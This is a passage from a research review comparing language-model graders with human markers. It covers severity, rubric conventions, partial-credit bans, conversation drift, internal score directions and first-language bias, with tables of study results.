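The nearest evidence on learners comes from Gayed, who trained a model on essays from only two TOEFL questions. Across the eight questions in TOEFL11, the model's QWK ranged from 0.677 to 0.730, and it was no higher on questions with topics close to those in its training. This is encouraging for a teacher who sets a new topic each week. But the model pulled marks toward the middle, rating as medium 42% of the essays that ETS had rated low and 27% of those it had rated high.

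The match held up less well across first languages. These are the shares of essays that the model put in the same band as ETS:

| ETS band | German speakers | Japanese speakers |
|---|---|---|
| Medium | 63.6% | 91.9% |
| High | 85.6% | 51.6% |

The overall agreement figures for the two groups, 76.5% and 79.1%, don't show this difference. In a class of Japanese speakers, the model would put nearly half of the strongest writers in the medium band. In a class of German speakers, it would grade most of the strongest writers correctly but misplace more than a third of the medium ones, mostly by marking them too high.

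Gayed gives two possible explanations. The model may give higher grades for features that are more common in essays by German speakers, which would be unfair. Or the German speakers' essays may be better than others in the same band, since the bands are broad enough to hide such a difference. Finer human marks would show which is right. Until then, a teacher whose students mostly share one first language can't assume that an agreement figure from a mixed group of test-takers applies to their class.

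## Why do a model's marks run lower or higher than a teacher's under the same rubric?

Models tend to mark work in programming, data science and proof courses lower than teachers do, even though the rubrics usually list what the work must contain and so should leave less room for severity than an essay scale. In one recent comparison, the gap was more than 40 marks out of 100. Models rank students in roughly the same order as teachers, so much of the disagreement is about how many marks to deduct for a fault. Researchers have proposed several causes but tested only some of them, and the same model can be too harsh on one exam and too generous on another.

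### Fifty-six data science projects

In *Iterated creation, grading, and revision of data science projects by language models*, Alexander (2026) had seven models mark 56 student projects that teaching assistants had already marked. Each project required a student to find a dataset, write code to clean and analyse it, and write a short paper on the findings. The comparison covers 22 rubric items worth 100 points.

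| Grader | Average difference from the assistants | Average error | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Sol | −48.1 | 48.1 | 0.61 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | −41.2 | 41.4 | 0.74 |
| GPT-6 Luna | −40.9 | 41.0 | 0.70 |
| GLM-5.3 Flash | −26.9 | 27.7 | 0.68 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | −21.3 | 22.3 | 0.71 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | −10.2 | 13.9 | 0.69 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 (50 projects) | −6.3 | 14.0 | 0.46 |

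GPT-6 Sol's average error is as large as its average difference, so it must have marked almost every project below the assistant's mark. Harsher models did not necessarily rank the projects worse. Opus 5.5 was the second harshest grader and had the highest correlation, while Haiku 4.5 came closest to the assistants' marks on average but ranked the projects worst.

Part of the gap may arise because graders had no execution report for the student projects. In Alexander's main experiment, they received this report, which listed the scripts that ran and whether the paper rendered (turned into a finished PDF). The rubric gives 0 on five items, worth 21 points in total, if the paper does not render. If the students' version of the rubric kept that rule, a grader that assumed no paper rendered would take off at most 21 points as a result. That could cover nearly all of DeepSeek's gap, but only about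 half of Opus 5.5's and less than half of Sol's.

The rubric also gives 0 for the whole project if the paper uses generated data, takes its data from one of three banned sources, fetches data from the provider's server, or shows any sign of being a class paper. The last rule could apply to many students, since they were writing for a class. Alexander does not report how many of their projects broke a rule or whether the zeros entered the totals. In the prompt for model-written projects, graders were to mark every item as usual and report a zero separately, so a sum over 22 items would probably leave the zeros out. The errors also suggest that zeros did not cause the gap. If zeros had caused it, marks for projects without one should have fallen both above and below the assistants' marks, but almost none of Sol's or Opus 5.5's were above.

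The models also differ in severity when neither problem arises. On one model-written project that ran without errors and broke none of the rules, Opus 5.5 gave 82%, Sol 92% and Gemini 100%. No person marked that project, so it is unclear which grader was right.

An earlier study of a similar assignment came much closer to human marks, but only after the researchers had adjusted the grader. In *Benchmarking AI Performance on End-to-End Data Science Projects*, Hughes and Alexander (2026) had two people mark 40 student projects on a 45-point rubric and add detail to it wherever they had disagreed. They then changed the prompts and settings until the totals from the grader, Claude Sonnet 4.5, came within 10% of the human ones. Claude averaged 25.4 points, while GPT-5.2 averaged 20.3 on the same projects. The two models' marks correlated at 0.85, so they largely agreed on which projects were better,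 but the adjustment had not made them equally severe. The researchers also instructed the grader to choose the lower mark whenever it was unsure between two, which would make almost any grader harsher.

### Conventions that the rubric leaves out

A teacher who applies a rubric also knows what the class has learned, which shortcuts the lectures allowed and which mistakes are common. In *When LLMs Help*, Mahinpei, Druchyna and Horta Ribeiro (2026) looked for the effect of this knowledge using 30 students' answers to the hardest proof question in an assignment for an undergraduate course on economics and computing. The question had five parts that build on each other. A graduate assistant, an undergraduate assistant and a system using OpenAI's o3-mini each marked every answer, choosing one level for the quality of the solution and one for the quality of the writing. The table shows how often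 each pair of graders chose the same level.

| | The two assistants | Graduate assistant and model | Undergraduate assistant and model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Solution, all five parts | 86.7% | 67.3% | 62.7% |
| Writing, all five parts | 95.3% | 82.0% | 78.7% |
| Solution, first part | 96.7% | 100% | 96.7% |
| Solution, last part | 93.3% | 33.3% | 33.3% |

The two assistants' disagreements with each other often involved an error that one of them had overlooked. When the model disagreed with them, it had often found a real mistake but placed the answer on a lower level than they did. In the rubric for a sample problem from the course, a fully correct solution earns 8 marks, one with "minor (but non-trivial) issues" earns 6.5, and one with significant partial progress earns 5. The rubric doesn't define which errors are minor, so a grader that treats a minor error as a serious gap can take off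 3 marks where an assistant would take off 1.5.

The model also gave lower marks to proofs that skipped steps, even when the course's conventions allowed it. The rubric requires "an appropriate level of detail", which only someone who knows the course can judge. The model sometimes marked a proof down because its strategy differed from the instructor's, although the prompt included an instruction, partly in capitals, that answers did not have to match the sample solution.

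Mahinpei and colleagues found these patterns by reading the disagreements, but they give no counts, so we can't tell which pattern lost students the most marks. A preliminary trial on four problems is consistent with the idea that graders differ mainly over how many marks to deduct for a mistake. On short answers, the model matched the human marker on 85% of the answers without a mistake and 25% of those with one. The model is old and small. A current one might recognise an unfamiliar strategy more easily, but it still wouldn't have a record of which steps the lecturer had told students to leave out.

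The bash exam comes closer to testing the effect of unwritten conventions, because the models marked the same answers with and without the instructors' list of common mistakes and deductions. The instructors' average final grade was 5.41 out of 10. This table shows how far below that each model's average fell.

| Model | Shortfall without the rubric | Shortfall with the rubric |
|---|---|---|
| GLM 5 | 0.80 | 0.41 |
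| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.68 | 0.36 |
| GPT 5.2 | 0.57 | 0.01 |
| Gemini 3.0 Pro | 0.43 | 0.02 |

Writing the conventions down removed about half the shortfall for two models and nearly all of it for the other two. The rubric also listed other acceptable answers, so some of the improvement may have come from those answers rather than the deductions.

Alonso-Carracedo and colleagues found another cause of low marks when they read individual answers. Some exam questions used files or folders that students had made in an earlier question. When a student who had correctly created a folder used its path in a later answer, the model took marks off because the path differed from the one in the official solution. The model graded each answer without the student's earlier ones, whereas a person marking the whole script would recognise the path. Putting the earlier answers in the prompt might fix part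 of this, but the team did not try it or report how often the error occurred.

Stating a marking convention in the prompt does not always close the gap between a model's marks and a teacher's. Jukiewicz (2025), in *A systematic comparison of Large Language Models for automated assignment assessment*, had 18 models mark 6,081 answers from four years of an introductory programming course. The prompt listed the topics in teaching order and told the models not to deduct marks for anything the class had not reached. Each answer could get 0, 0.5 or 1. The teachers' average was 0.726, and the models' averages ranged from 0.290 for GPT-4.1 nano to 0.608 for Claude 3.5 Haiku.

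The teachers and the models again differed on how many marks to take off for a mistake. The teachers gave full marks to 63% of the answers, and their average implies that they gave 0 to about 18%. GPT-5 gave 0 to 48%. Jukiewicz describes an "almost correct" answer as one that may work in some cases and fail in others, but the printed prompt contains only the three labels "correct", "almost correct" and "incorrect". The models therefore had no definition of how wrong a program must be to count as "incorrect". Jukiewicz did not test whether adding the descriptions would have raised the marks.

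### Instructions that forbid partial credit

The clearest experiment on severity changed the wording of the prompt. Habibullah and colleagues graded their 35-mark computer vision exam with a prompt that called the model a "strict but fair" teaching assistant. They then replaced that line with three sentences that called the model harsh, told it to give the lowest defensible score to anything incomplete, faulty or outside the rubric, and ended with "Never give partial credit if the task does not run correctly."

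With the new wording, 14 of 17 open-weight models were off by an average of at least 8 marks. Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-Small-24B gave an average of 0.00 out of 35, and GLM-4-9B gave 0.56. Larger models were not reliably less prone to large errors.

The team then tested the sentences separately on three models. The line calling the model harsh changed the average error by less than 2 marks, and replacing "harsh" with "fair" while keeping the other two sentences did not fix the grading. The ban on partial credit alone made Llama and Mistral give almost every student zero. For the third model, Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, the instruction to give the lowest defensible score worsened the grading more than the ban did.

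Habibullah and colleagues suggest that the ban conflicts with a rubric that awards marks for each part. Some of the replies fit that explanation. In two runs they checked by hand, 20% and 43% of the submissions marked zero came with a written comment that listed partial credit. The explanation does not cover every case, though. If the conflict were the cause, removing the list of separately marked items should have helped, but it made the collapse worse.

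The same three sentences affected stronger commercial models much less, but they still raised GPT-5.5's average error from 2.43 to 4.43 marks and Claude Opus 5's from 3.54 to 5.17. Those are large increases from a few words that a teacher might add without much thought. Pathak and colleagues' line-by-line grader gave yes-or-no verdicts, which also ruled out partial credit and may have had a similar effect.

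Asking a grader to be flexible seems to change its marks less than banning partial credit does. The proof-course prompt already allowed other approaches, and Ma and colleagues found only a small difference between flexible and strict prompts when they tested graders on competition proofs.

### Are the teachers too generous?

Jukiewicz suggests that the teachers may have been tired, inattentive or lenient, partly because the models agreed with each other so well. GPT-5's ICC was 0.871 with the most common mark among the 18 models but 0.378 with the teachers. That comparison is partly circular, since GPT-5's own mark counted towards the most common one. Jukiewicz also points out that models which share a fault will agree on it. A second teacher who marked the same answers without seeing the first set of marks would have been a better check.

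Three instructors marked the bash exam and agreed closely, so one careless marker can't explain why the models' marks differed from theirs. But instructors who have taught together may share a generous habit, such as giving half marks for a command with the right idea and the wrong syntax. The habit is then part of the course's standard, and students can reasonably expect a grader to follow it. Kucia and colleagues suspected something similar when raters marked learners' grammar more leniently than models did.

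*Mark My Works Autograder for Programming Courses* (Qiu, Azimi and Lensky, 2026) also suggests that the human markers were lenient, but its data can't support the claim. The paper describes a pilot at UNSW Canberra, an Australian university campus, of a system that divides a programming assignment into small modules (24 for one 100-point assignment) and marks each with its own prompt. The team ran it on 120 submissions to a first-year engineering course. The system flagged 41 for manual review with a preliminary score of zero, and the team compared its marks for the other 79 with the tutors' marks.

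The correlation between the system's marks and the tutors' was −0.177, which is not significantly different from zero. The system's average was 59.95, roughly 19 points below the tutors' estimated average of about 79 on the 79 submissions that both marked. The tutors' published average of 80.53 covers 184 submissions, so the estimate for the shared ones comes from the paper's regression line, which must pass through both averages.

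Severity alone would not destroy the correlation, as Alexander's harshest graders show. With 79 submissions, a 95% interval for the correlation runs from about −0.38 to 0.05, so this system did not detect even a modest part of what the tutors rewarded. Qiu and colleagues print an example that suggests why. The tutor praised the student's documentation and reuse of code, while the system reported that the code and text for both problems were missing. If the files did not reach the model, the marks are evidence of a software fault and little evidence of how models or tutors judge programs.

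Two markers can produce the same distribution of marks while giving the low marks to completely different students, which is roughly what a correlation near zero means. Qiu and colleagues find it somewhat reassuring that both sets of marks have a similar distribution, with most students near the top and a tail of low marks, but that similarity doesn't show that the markers agree on individual students.

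### Marking many scripts in one conversation

If a teacher pastes one script after another into the same chat window, the model has every earlier script and mark in its context when it grades the next one. *Impacts of Histories and Models on LLM Grading* (Zhou, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested this effect at City University of Hong Kong, using reports that graduate students in software engineering wrote about research papers. Grok 4.1 Fast graded 50 reports separately, then in one conversation in order of file name, and then in another in reverse order. The team did each of these three times and averaged the grades.

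Grades from either conversation differed significantly from the separate grades (p < 0.001), but the two conversations did not differ significantly from each other (p = 0.151). The presence of earlier reports therefore affected the overall level of the grades more clearly than their order did. The ranking of students also changed, with an ICC for consistency with the separate grades of 0.374 for file-name order and 0.511 for reverse order. When Grok marked the full set of 180 reports separately several times, the lowest ICC between two runs was 0.67. The 0.374 and 0.511 figures compare averages of three runs, which should be steadier than single runs, so their gap from 0.67 probably understates how much the conversation disturbed the grading.

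Separate grading also found more of the weak reports, but the sample was small. Of the 12 reports that the teaching assistants had graded B or below, separate grading placed 5 (41.7%) in its own bottom fifth, compared with 4 (33.3%) and 3 (25.0%) in the two conversations.

Zhou and colleagues do not report whether the conversation made Grok harsher or more generous, and they found no simple trend in the average mark. Drift can therefore explain why two students with similar work get different marks, but not why models usually give lower marks than teachers. It also can't explain most of the gaps described here, because the models in the other studies generally graded each piece of work in a fresh request.

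Other students' scripts in the same conversation disturbed the marks in Hong Kong, while the bash exam had errors because a student's own earlier answers were missing. To address both problems, a teacher could start a new request for each student and include that student's whole script.

### How strong the evidence is for each cause

The table separates the causes that researchers have varied in an experiment from those they have inferred afterwards.

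| Possible cause | Kind of evidence | Effect on marks |
|---|---|---|
| Unwritten course conventions | Partial experiment on the bash exam, which also added acceptable answers; reading of disagreements in the proof course | Models mark lower, and a detailed rubric closes half the gap or more |
| Literal reading of what a criterion requires | Reading of disagreements only | Models mark lower for skipped steps and unfamiliar methods |
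| Bans on partial credit | Direct experiment on two exams | Usually much lower, with near-total collapse for some open-weight models |
| Generous human markers | Suggestion only | Models would look harsh without being so |
| Earlier scripts in the same conversation | Direct experiment with one model and 50 reports | Marks and rankings change, in no reported direction |

Several of these could operate at once in Alexander's comparison, and the size of the gap there does not reveal how much each contributes.

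### When models give more than teachers

Severity depends on the exam as well as the model. Habibullah and colleagues repeated their experiment on a machine learning exam with 1,038 students and about 65 marks. With the ordinary prompt, 15 of the 17 open-weight models marked higher than the human graders. Llama-3.1-8B gave a sample of students an average of 19.8 on the computer vision exam, where the human average was 25.3, and 40.5 on the machine learning exam, where the human average was 30.9. The model was about 16% of the available marks below the human average on the first exam and 15% above it on the second. Gemini 2.0 Flash showed a similar reversal between the two Estonian exams.

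The harsh wording improved seven models' grading on the machine learning exam because it offset some of their generosity. Habibullah and colleagues warn against reading this as a sign of robust grading. The same wording improved none of the 17 models on the computer vision exam, and a teacher who tested it only on the machine learning exam might adopt it for a course where it would fail most of the class.

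A model can also be too harsh on some answers and too generous on others in the same exam. With the full rubric, GPT 5.2's average on the bash exam almost exactly matched the instructors'. But it gave no marks to 213 answers and full marks to 381, while the instructors gave no marks to about 350 and full marks to about 557. It gave too many marks to many worthless answers and too few to many correct ones, and the two errors cancelled out in the average.

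The most worrying generosity is towards serious faults. Alexander made seven copies of a high-scoring model-written project, put one fault in each, and had every model mark each copy three times. In one copy, the code generated random numbers that the paper presented as downloaded earthquake data. Six models gave it 0, but Haiku 4.5 gave it 100%. Another copy had a wrong headline result, and its average mark was 92%, only 3 points below the sound version's. Gemini 3.8 Flash gave both this copy and the sound version 100%, and Opus 5.5, the harshest grader of the sound version, gave both 82%.

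## Do the marks measure the skills that the rubric names?

Two graders can give the same mark for different reasons. Suppose a learner writes a short essay with a good argument and many grammatical errors. A human marker gives it 3 out of 5 because of the grammar, and a model gives it 3 because it is short. Agreement measures count this as a perfect match.

Marks based on length will match marks based on accuracy as long as the two go together, as they probably do in most classes. The marks will differ for a student who writes long, inaccurate essays or short, polished ones. Agreement across a whole class is therefore least informative about students whose skills are uneven. English learners are a common example, since their ideas may be well ahead of their English.

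At the three British universities, machine marks correlated reliably with 20 of 33 surface features and human marks with only five, so the machine and human graders probably relied on different evidence. But correlations can't establish what a grader relied on. For that, researchers have to examine the model's internals, or change one thing about the work and see whether the mark changes.

### Reading and pushing a model's internal score

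Huang, Wang and Hsieh (2026), in *Inside the Scorer*, did both with BESTEP, an English test for college students in Taiwan. They ran 25 open-weight models on 75 responses that people had already marked. All 25 models were base models, which are trained to continue text but not to follow instructions. The largest had 10.3 billion parameters, the numbers that a model learns.

The BESTEP rubric has six criteria, four of which apply to each task, but the dataset records only one overall mark per response. As a model reads a prompt, each of its layers produces a long list of numbers called activations. Huang and colleagues recorded the activations at the point where the model would write its mark, then used a simple formula to predict the human mark from them. They predicted each response's mark with the formula fitted to all the other responses. The table shows the results as R², where 1 is perfect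 prediction and 0 is no better than guessing the average mark.

| | Short answers | Opinion emails | Essays |
|---|---|---|---|
| Responses | 21 | 24 | 30 |
| Average length in words | 47 | 117 | 214 |
| R² at each model's best layer, average | 0.43 | 0.63 | 0.77 |
| Models clearly better than chance | 9 of 25 | 22 of 25 | 25 of 25 |

The human mark is therefore easy to predict from the models' activity on the longer tasks. The averages are somewhat too high because they use the best of 16 to 42 layers. A formula like this can also predict marks from anything that correlates with good marks, so its success doesn't show that the model uses the information. The signal was typically about a third weaker by the last layer, and in 14 of the 75 combinations of model and task, predictions from the last layer were worse than guessing the average mark.

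The next step was to find a direction in the model's activations for each criterion. Llama 3.3 70B rewrote 26 high-scoring responses, making them worse on one criterion at a time and changing the others as little as possible. "Three tours will be given" became "Three tour will be give" in the version with damaged grammar, and "tours" became "tuors" in the version with damaged spelling. The average difference in activations between the originals and the versions damaged on one criterion gives the direction for that criterion, a set of changes to the activations that should make a response look better on it.

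The criteria had partly separate directions in the emails and essays, but in the short answers the directions for grammar and spelling were statistically the same. The rewriting may explain some of this, because the spelling version of this response also lost capital letters, which a model could treat as a grammar error.

Huang and colleagues then added a direction to a model's activations while it read a damaged response, and measured the change in the mark it was about to give. They calculated that mark by averaging the possible marks, weighted by the model's probabilities, so 60% on a 3 and 40% on a 4 gives 3.4. They reasoned that if the model controls each criterion separately, the grammar direction should raise the mark of a response with damaged grammar more than the vocabulary direction does.

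The effect on the mark hardly depended on whether the direction matched the criterion. Pushing along a criterion's own direction raised the mark by 0.17 to 0.36 for five of the six criteria and had no detectable effect for the relevance of the argument. The matching direction's effect was only 0.0074 of a mark larger than a mismatched one's, or 1.74% of the average effect. This advantage was about 8% for the quarter of directions measured most reliably, and 1.9% among the seven models whose marks correlated with the human marks at 0.6 or more.

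Huang and colleagues conclude that these models have one shared control, which the criteria move with different strengths, rather than a separate control for each criterion. Their measurements may not distinguish the two, because they recorded only the overall mark. Suppose a grader marks four criteria separately and averages them. An essay with damaged grammar gets a 2 for grammar and a 5 on each of the others, so its average is 4.25. Raising the grammar mark by one level makes the average 4.5, and so does raising vocabulary from 5 to 6. This grader has four independent controls, yet raising the mark for the damaged criterion improves the overall mark no more than raising another.

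The team also removed the overlap between each pair of directions and pushed the model along what remained of each. Compared with a random push, the remainder of the matching direction raised the mark by 0.194 and that of the other by 0.181. This result is consistent with one shared control, but also with separate criteria that count about equally. A better test would have the model mark each criterion separately and check whether a push on grammar changes the vocabulary mark.

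Of the six criterion directions, the one for spelling and punctuation was the strongest. A direction learned from the human marks raised the models' marks less than the criterion directions did. Huang and colleagues suggest, but do not claim to have shown, that the models' overall marks may depend more on surface features than on the quality that human marks reflect.

### The halo effect

If the model has a shared control for several criteria, Huang and colleagues suggest two possible explanations. The model may merge criteria that the test keeps separate, or it may have learned the halo effect from human markers. A fluent essay might then get a slightly higher mark for its argument, and a badly spelled one might get a lower mark for its vocabulary.

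Marks for different criteria can rise and fall together without any halo, since good writers tend to be good at most things. The very high correlations between traits in Bannò and colleagues' study therefore can't show how much comes from the writers and how much from the raters. Researchers can separate the two with an experiment that damages only an essay's spelling. If raters then lower its mark for argument, the cause is halo.

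The BESTEP study came close to this experiment. Two trained raters, working separately, compared each of the 104 damaged responses with its original, knowing that only one criterion had changed. They named the damaged criterion correctly every time. But they did not mark the damaged versions criterion by criterion, so the study does not show whether they would have lowered only the mark for the damaged criterion. Without such marks, Huang and colleagues can't tell which of their two interpretations is right.

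The models in this study were also poor graders. The typical correlation between a model's marks and the human marks was 0.41, and no model reached 0.8. Each direction was based on only 5 to 12 pairs of responses from one test, and all the models used the same grading prompt. A teacher would probably use a far larger model that has learned to follow instructions, so the 2% figure may not apply to it. The study is still a good reason to check a model's separate marks for grammar and vocabulary before giving them to a student as a diagnosis.

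### The reasons that graders write down

Most models will explain their marks, which seems to offer an easier check. *Comparison of Scoring Rationales Between Large Language Models and Human Raters* (Hua, Jiao and Song, 2025) compared models' explanations with those of a certified marker. American college students had written 30 emails in Chinese for a question from the Advanced Placement exam. Seven models were given examples, then marked each email from 0 to 6 and gave reasons.

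To compare the explanations, the team turned each one into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, then scored how closely the lists matched, with 1 meaning identical. The table omits Gemini 2.0, which had only one email in the last column.

| Model | QWK with the marker | Similarity of reasons, same mark | Similarity of reasons, marks one apart |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.865 | 0.45 | 0.46 |
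| GPT-4 | 0.827 | 0.43 | 0.48 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.804 | 0.57 | 0.62 |
| OpenAI o1 | 0.657 | 0.60 | 0.61 |
| GPT-3.5 | 0.632 | 0.46 | 0.54 |
| Gemini 1.5 | 0.436 | 0.45 | 0.42 |

For five of the six models, Hua and colleagues' figures show that the model's and the marker's explanations were slightly less alike when the marks matched, although the paper concludes the opposite. GPT-4o agreed with the marker almost as well as a second marker did (0.874), yet its explanations were no closer to the marker's than GPT-3.5's were. The explanations from o1 were the closest of all when the marks matched, although its marks agreed with the marker's much less than GPT-4o's did.

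The similarity measure is crude. All the explanations discuss the same three criteria, so they share much of their vocabulary, and "a wide range of vocabulary" may score as similar to "a narrow range of vocabulary". The team also deleted every non-English character before comparing the texts, which removed any Chinese that a grader had quoted from a student's email. Those quotations would have been the best evidence of what the grader had noticed. Because the study covers 30 emails and one marker's reasons, it is more useful as a demonstration of a method than as an evaluation of the models.

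Even a perfect match of reasons would not show that the marks measure the skills in the rubric, because a model can write a sensible explanation that did not produce its mark. In Habibullah and colleagues' experiment, some students received a zero even though the comments on their work suggested that they had earned some credit.

### A slot for each sub-skill

Test companies can limit the problem through the design of the score. The Duolingo English Test, which people take online at home, divides writing into sub-skills and gives each its own slot in the score. A language model's rating can enter only the slot for the sub-skill it rates, and the company can measure how much each slot contributed. Huang and colleagues take this description from a 2026 report on the test by Nitin Madnani, Phoebe Mulcaire and Danwei Cai, who object that having a model produce the whole score "cedes both control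 and verifiability".

With invented weights, the arithmetic looks like this:

$$\text{score} = 0.25\,g + 0.25\,v + 0.25\,o + 0.25\,c$$

Here $g$, $v$, $o$ and $c$ are scores for grammar, vocabulary, organisation and content. If a language model supplies only $c$, and software that counts errors supplies $g$, a one-mark error by the model changes the total by a quarter of a mark. Anyone checking the result can trace the error to the content score. If a model marks the whole essay, the same misjudgement could change the total by any amount, and a checker could not see the cause.

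The slots don't guarantee that each score measures what its label names. If a model's content rating reflects a general impression, fluent writers get credit for fluency in the content slot as well as in the fluency slot. If all four ratings reflect a general impression, so does the total, whatever the weights. Having separate slots does let the company test each one against human marks for its sub-skill and replace the parts that fail.

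The scoring method can also limit what a test covers. *Testing Academic Language Proficiency* (Cushing, 2025) argues that Duolingo's commitment to automated questions and scoring limits how fully its test can represent academic English. The TOEFL, by comparison, has students combine information from several texts when they write and speak. ETS, which owns the TOEFL, published the report and so has an interest in its conclusion, but the argument is plausible because test makers have a reason to leave out skills that are hard to score separately.

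A teacher can copy the design on a small scale by having the model return a mark for each rubric line and adding up the marks outside the model, as Pathak and colleagues did for Java programs. The teacher can then check the marks for one rubric line across the whole class, which is not possible with a single overall mark.

### First language and fairness

A grader that responds to the wrong evidence may treat some groups of students worse than others. Comparing average marks alone can't detect this. Burleigh, Holmes and colleagues (2025), in *Identifying Limitations and Bias in ChatGPT Essay Scores*, had GPT-4o mark about 5,200 American school essays left out of the public version of the ASAP 2.0 collection. English learners scored 0.34 standard deviations lower than other students. The team considers the gap too small to matter in practice and notes that it is in line with the human marks.

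The gap doesn't prove bias, because a fair grader would also give learners lower marks if their essays were weaker. A biased grader can also match the human gap if it bunches its marks, because bunching shrinks the differences between all groups. GPT-4o bunched its marks and gave no essay a 6. Suppose human markers score learners 0.5 marks below other students. A grader that shrinks that gap to 0.3 and then takes 0.2 off the learners for their phrasing also produces a gap of 0.5. Burleigh and colleagues recommend comparing students whose work is of equal quality, which they had not done.

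Yang, Raković and colleagues (2025), in *Does the Prompt-based Large Language Model Recognize Students' Demographics and Introduce Bias*, took quality into account. GPT-4o marked 5,592 essays by American pupils on six topics, using a scale of 1 to 6. In a separate session, it guessed from each essay whether the writer was a native speaker of English. When it guessed correctly, its marks for non-native speakers were further from the human marks than its marks for native speakers, by 0.21 on average. When it guessed wrongly or was unsure, there was almost no difference.

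Among the essays with correct guesses, first language accounted for 5.5% of the variation in the difference between GPT-4o's marks and the human ones. The share rose to 9.3% after the team controlled for the human mark, so the language effect was larger when comparing essays of similar quality.

GPT-4o's guesses about which pupils were non-native speakers can't explain why it marked pupils differently, because the guesses and the marks came from separate sessions. The learners it identified were probably those with the most visible errors, and essays with many visible errors may be harder for it to mark as people do. Its guesses were also not especially accurate. Only about 10% of the essays were by non-native speakers, and on five of the six topics, answering "native" every time would have been right more often. The exception was distance learning, which supplied two thirds of the non-native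 essays.

Gayed had far more learners' essays and compared writers whom ETS had put in the same band. The fine-tuned model favoured speakers of European languages over speakers of East Asian ones, and uneven training data doesn't explain this. The 480 training essays included 56 by Korean speakers and 52 by Spanish speakers, but the model marked Korean speakers well below the average for their band and Spanish speakers above it. Chinese speakers wrote the most training essays, and the model marked them low too. Gayed also cites an earlier study in which a fine-tuned GPT-3.5 marked German speakers most generously on essays from the same collection.

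The open question was whether some groups write better than others within a band. ETS's own figures allow a rough estimate. It rated 43% of the essays by speakers of German, French, Italian and Spanish as high, against 22% of those by speakers of Japanese, Korean and Chinese. If the marks in each group follow a bell curve, the European group's medium essays should sit a little higher within the band. Human marks also contain errors. A medium mark is more likely to be an underestimate for a writer from a stronger group, so the average true quality of such essays is

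$$r \times (\text{average mark in the band}) + (1 - r) \times (\text{average mark of the whole group})$$

where $r$ is the reliability of the human marks. The table compares Gayed's gaps, in marks on a 0 to 5 scale, with the gaps that this estimate gives for two assumed values of $r$.

| ETS band | Gap in the model's marks | Expected gap, $r$ = 0.8 | Expected gap, $r$ = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 0.21 | about 0.11 | about 0.07 |
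| Medium | 0.33 | about 0.17 | about 0.13 |
| High | 0.30 | about 0.25 | about 0.20 |

On these assumptions, real differences in quality account for a third to a half of the gap in the lower two bands and most of it in the high band. The remainder, one or two tenths of a mark, could be bias. It is small for an individual essay, but it always favours the same groups and can decide the result for a student near a boundary. With ETS's original marks, which are unpublished, these shares could be measured instead of estimated.

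Writing answers specifically for an experiment is the most direct way to hold their quality constant. Jadhav, Danve and Shaw (2026), in *Implicit Grading Bias in Large Language Models*, wrote correct answers to 20 essay questions, 20 mathematics questions and 20 Python tasks. They made three more versions of each answer, one with grammatical errors, one with slang and one with phrasing typical of non-native speakers, and tried to keep the content the same. Llama 3.3 70B and Qwen 2.5 72B graded every version from 1 to 10. They were instructed to judge only the content and not to penalise grammar, informal language or non-standard English.

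| Change to the essay | Marks lost, Llama 3.3 70B | Marks lost, Qwen 2.5 72B |
|---|---|---|
| Informal language | 1.90 | 1.20 |
| Non-native phrasing | 1.35 | 0.90 |
| Grammatical errors | 0.60 | 0.30 |

All six losses are statistically significant. Marks for content fell when only the wording had changed, as the halo effect predicts. The gap between non-native and standard phrasing, about one mark out of ten, is larger than the gaps in Gayed's study, though the models, scales and instructions differ too much for a close comparison.

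The researchers wrote every version themselves, and some of the lost marks may be deserved, since an argument can easily become less precise in slang. The two models are also old, and a current one might follow the instruction better. Taking marks off for non-native phrasing could be correct on a test of English, where the rubric scores language, but it is a fault in grading a history essay. A teacher needs to know which criterion a mark belongs to before calling a language effect bias, which is another reason to score content and language on separate lines of the rubric.

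### Code: reasoning or likeness to the expected program?

Jadhav and colleagues' rewrites hardly affected the programming marks. None of the six comparisons was significant, and the largest loss was 0.15 of a mark. That is reassuring for students with weak English. But the rewrites did not change how a program works, so the experiment doesn't show whether a grader gives marks for sound reasoning or only for matching an expected program.

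Two answers to the anagram problem would help show whether marks depend on sound reasoning or on resemblance to the expected answer. In the first, a student gives each letter its own prime number, multiplies the numbers for each string, and compares the two products. Every whole number has only one set of prime factors, so the products match only if the strings are anagrams, provided the program can hold numbers that large. The reasoning is excellent, but the program looks like none of the three routes in the rubric. The second answer is the one-table program without its length check, which is nearly identical to the expected answer but accepts "act" and "tacs".

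A grader that rewards reasoning should rank the prime-number program above the broken one. A grader that rewards similarity would do the reverse, and so might a careful person who followed the step list exactly, because the list gives no marks for prime numbers or for the length check. In this case the validity problem is in the rubric, and a grader that followed it exactly would reproduce the problem.

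Published studies of student code don't seem to include this pair of tests, but several results are relevant. On Pathak and colleagues' algorithm problems, similarity to the model solution, measured by CodeBERTScore, hardly correlated with the human marks, while the marks from the ensemble with a specific rubric correlated strongly with them. The language models must therefore have responded to more than similarity. However, the grader in the proof course sometimes marked down strategies that differed from the instructor's.

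Marks from a person or a language model do not show whether a student worked out a solution or remembered it. The model solutions for the algorithm problems came from a public website, and a student who had memorised one would get full marks from either grader. If the course is meant to teach problem-solving, a new question would improve the validity of the marks more than a better grader would.

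## How can a grader be tested and corrected before its marks count?

A teacher can find most of the faults described so far by trying the grader on the course's own scripts before any mark reaches a student. The checks that need almost no human marking should come first. Having two people separately mark a sample of scripts takes more work, but without it nobody can tell how severe the grader is or how well it ranks the class. About 30 such scripts are enough to find and correct a large bias, but a small bias or a gap between groups of students can take hundreds.

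Test results apply only to the combination of model, prompt and rubric that the teacher tried. In *LLM Raters of Writing and Reasoning* (2026), GPT-4o scored school pupils' written evaluations of scientific evidence, using a rubric, sample answers and repeated scoring. Its kappa with human scorers was 0.731 to 0.754. When the researchers removed the context from the prompts and also removed human oversight, kappa fell to −0.051, about chance level. Because they made both changes at once, it is unclear which caused the drop, but a teacher who edits a prompt after testing it should test it again.

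### Anchor scripts

An anchor script is one whose correct mark the teacher already knows. Lin used a blank sheet and a sheet of official answers, which test only the two ends of the scale. A teacher can add a half-finished answer, a correct answer by an unusual route, and a fluent answer that is wrong. ETS's *Best Practices for Constructed-Response Scoring* (2021) similarly recommends that the sample scripts used to train human raters include unusual answers and carry marks that experts have agreed on.

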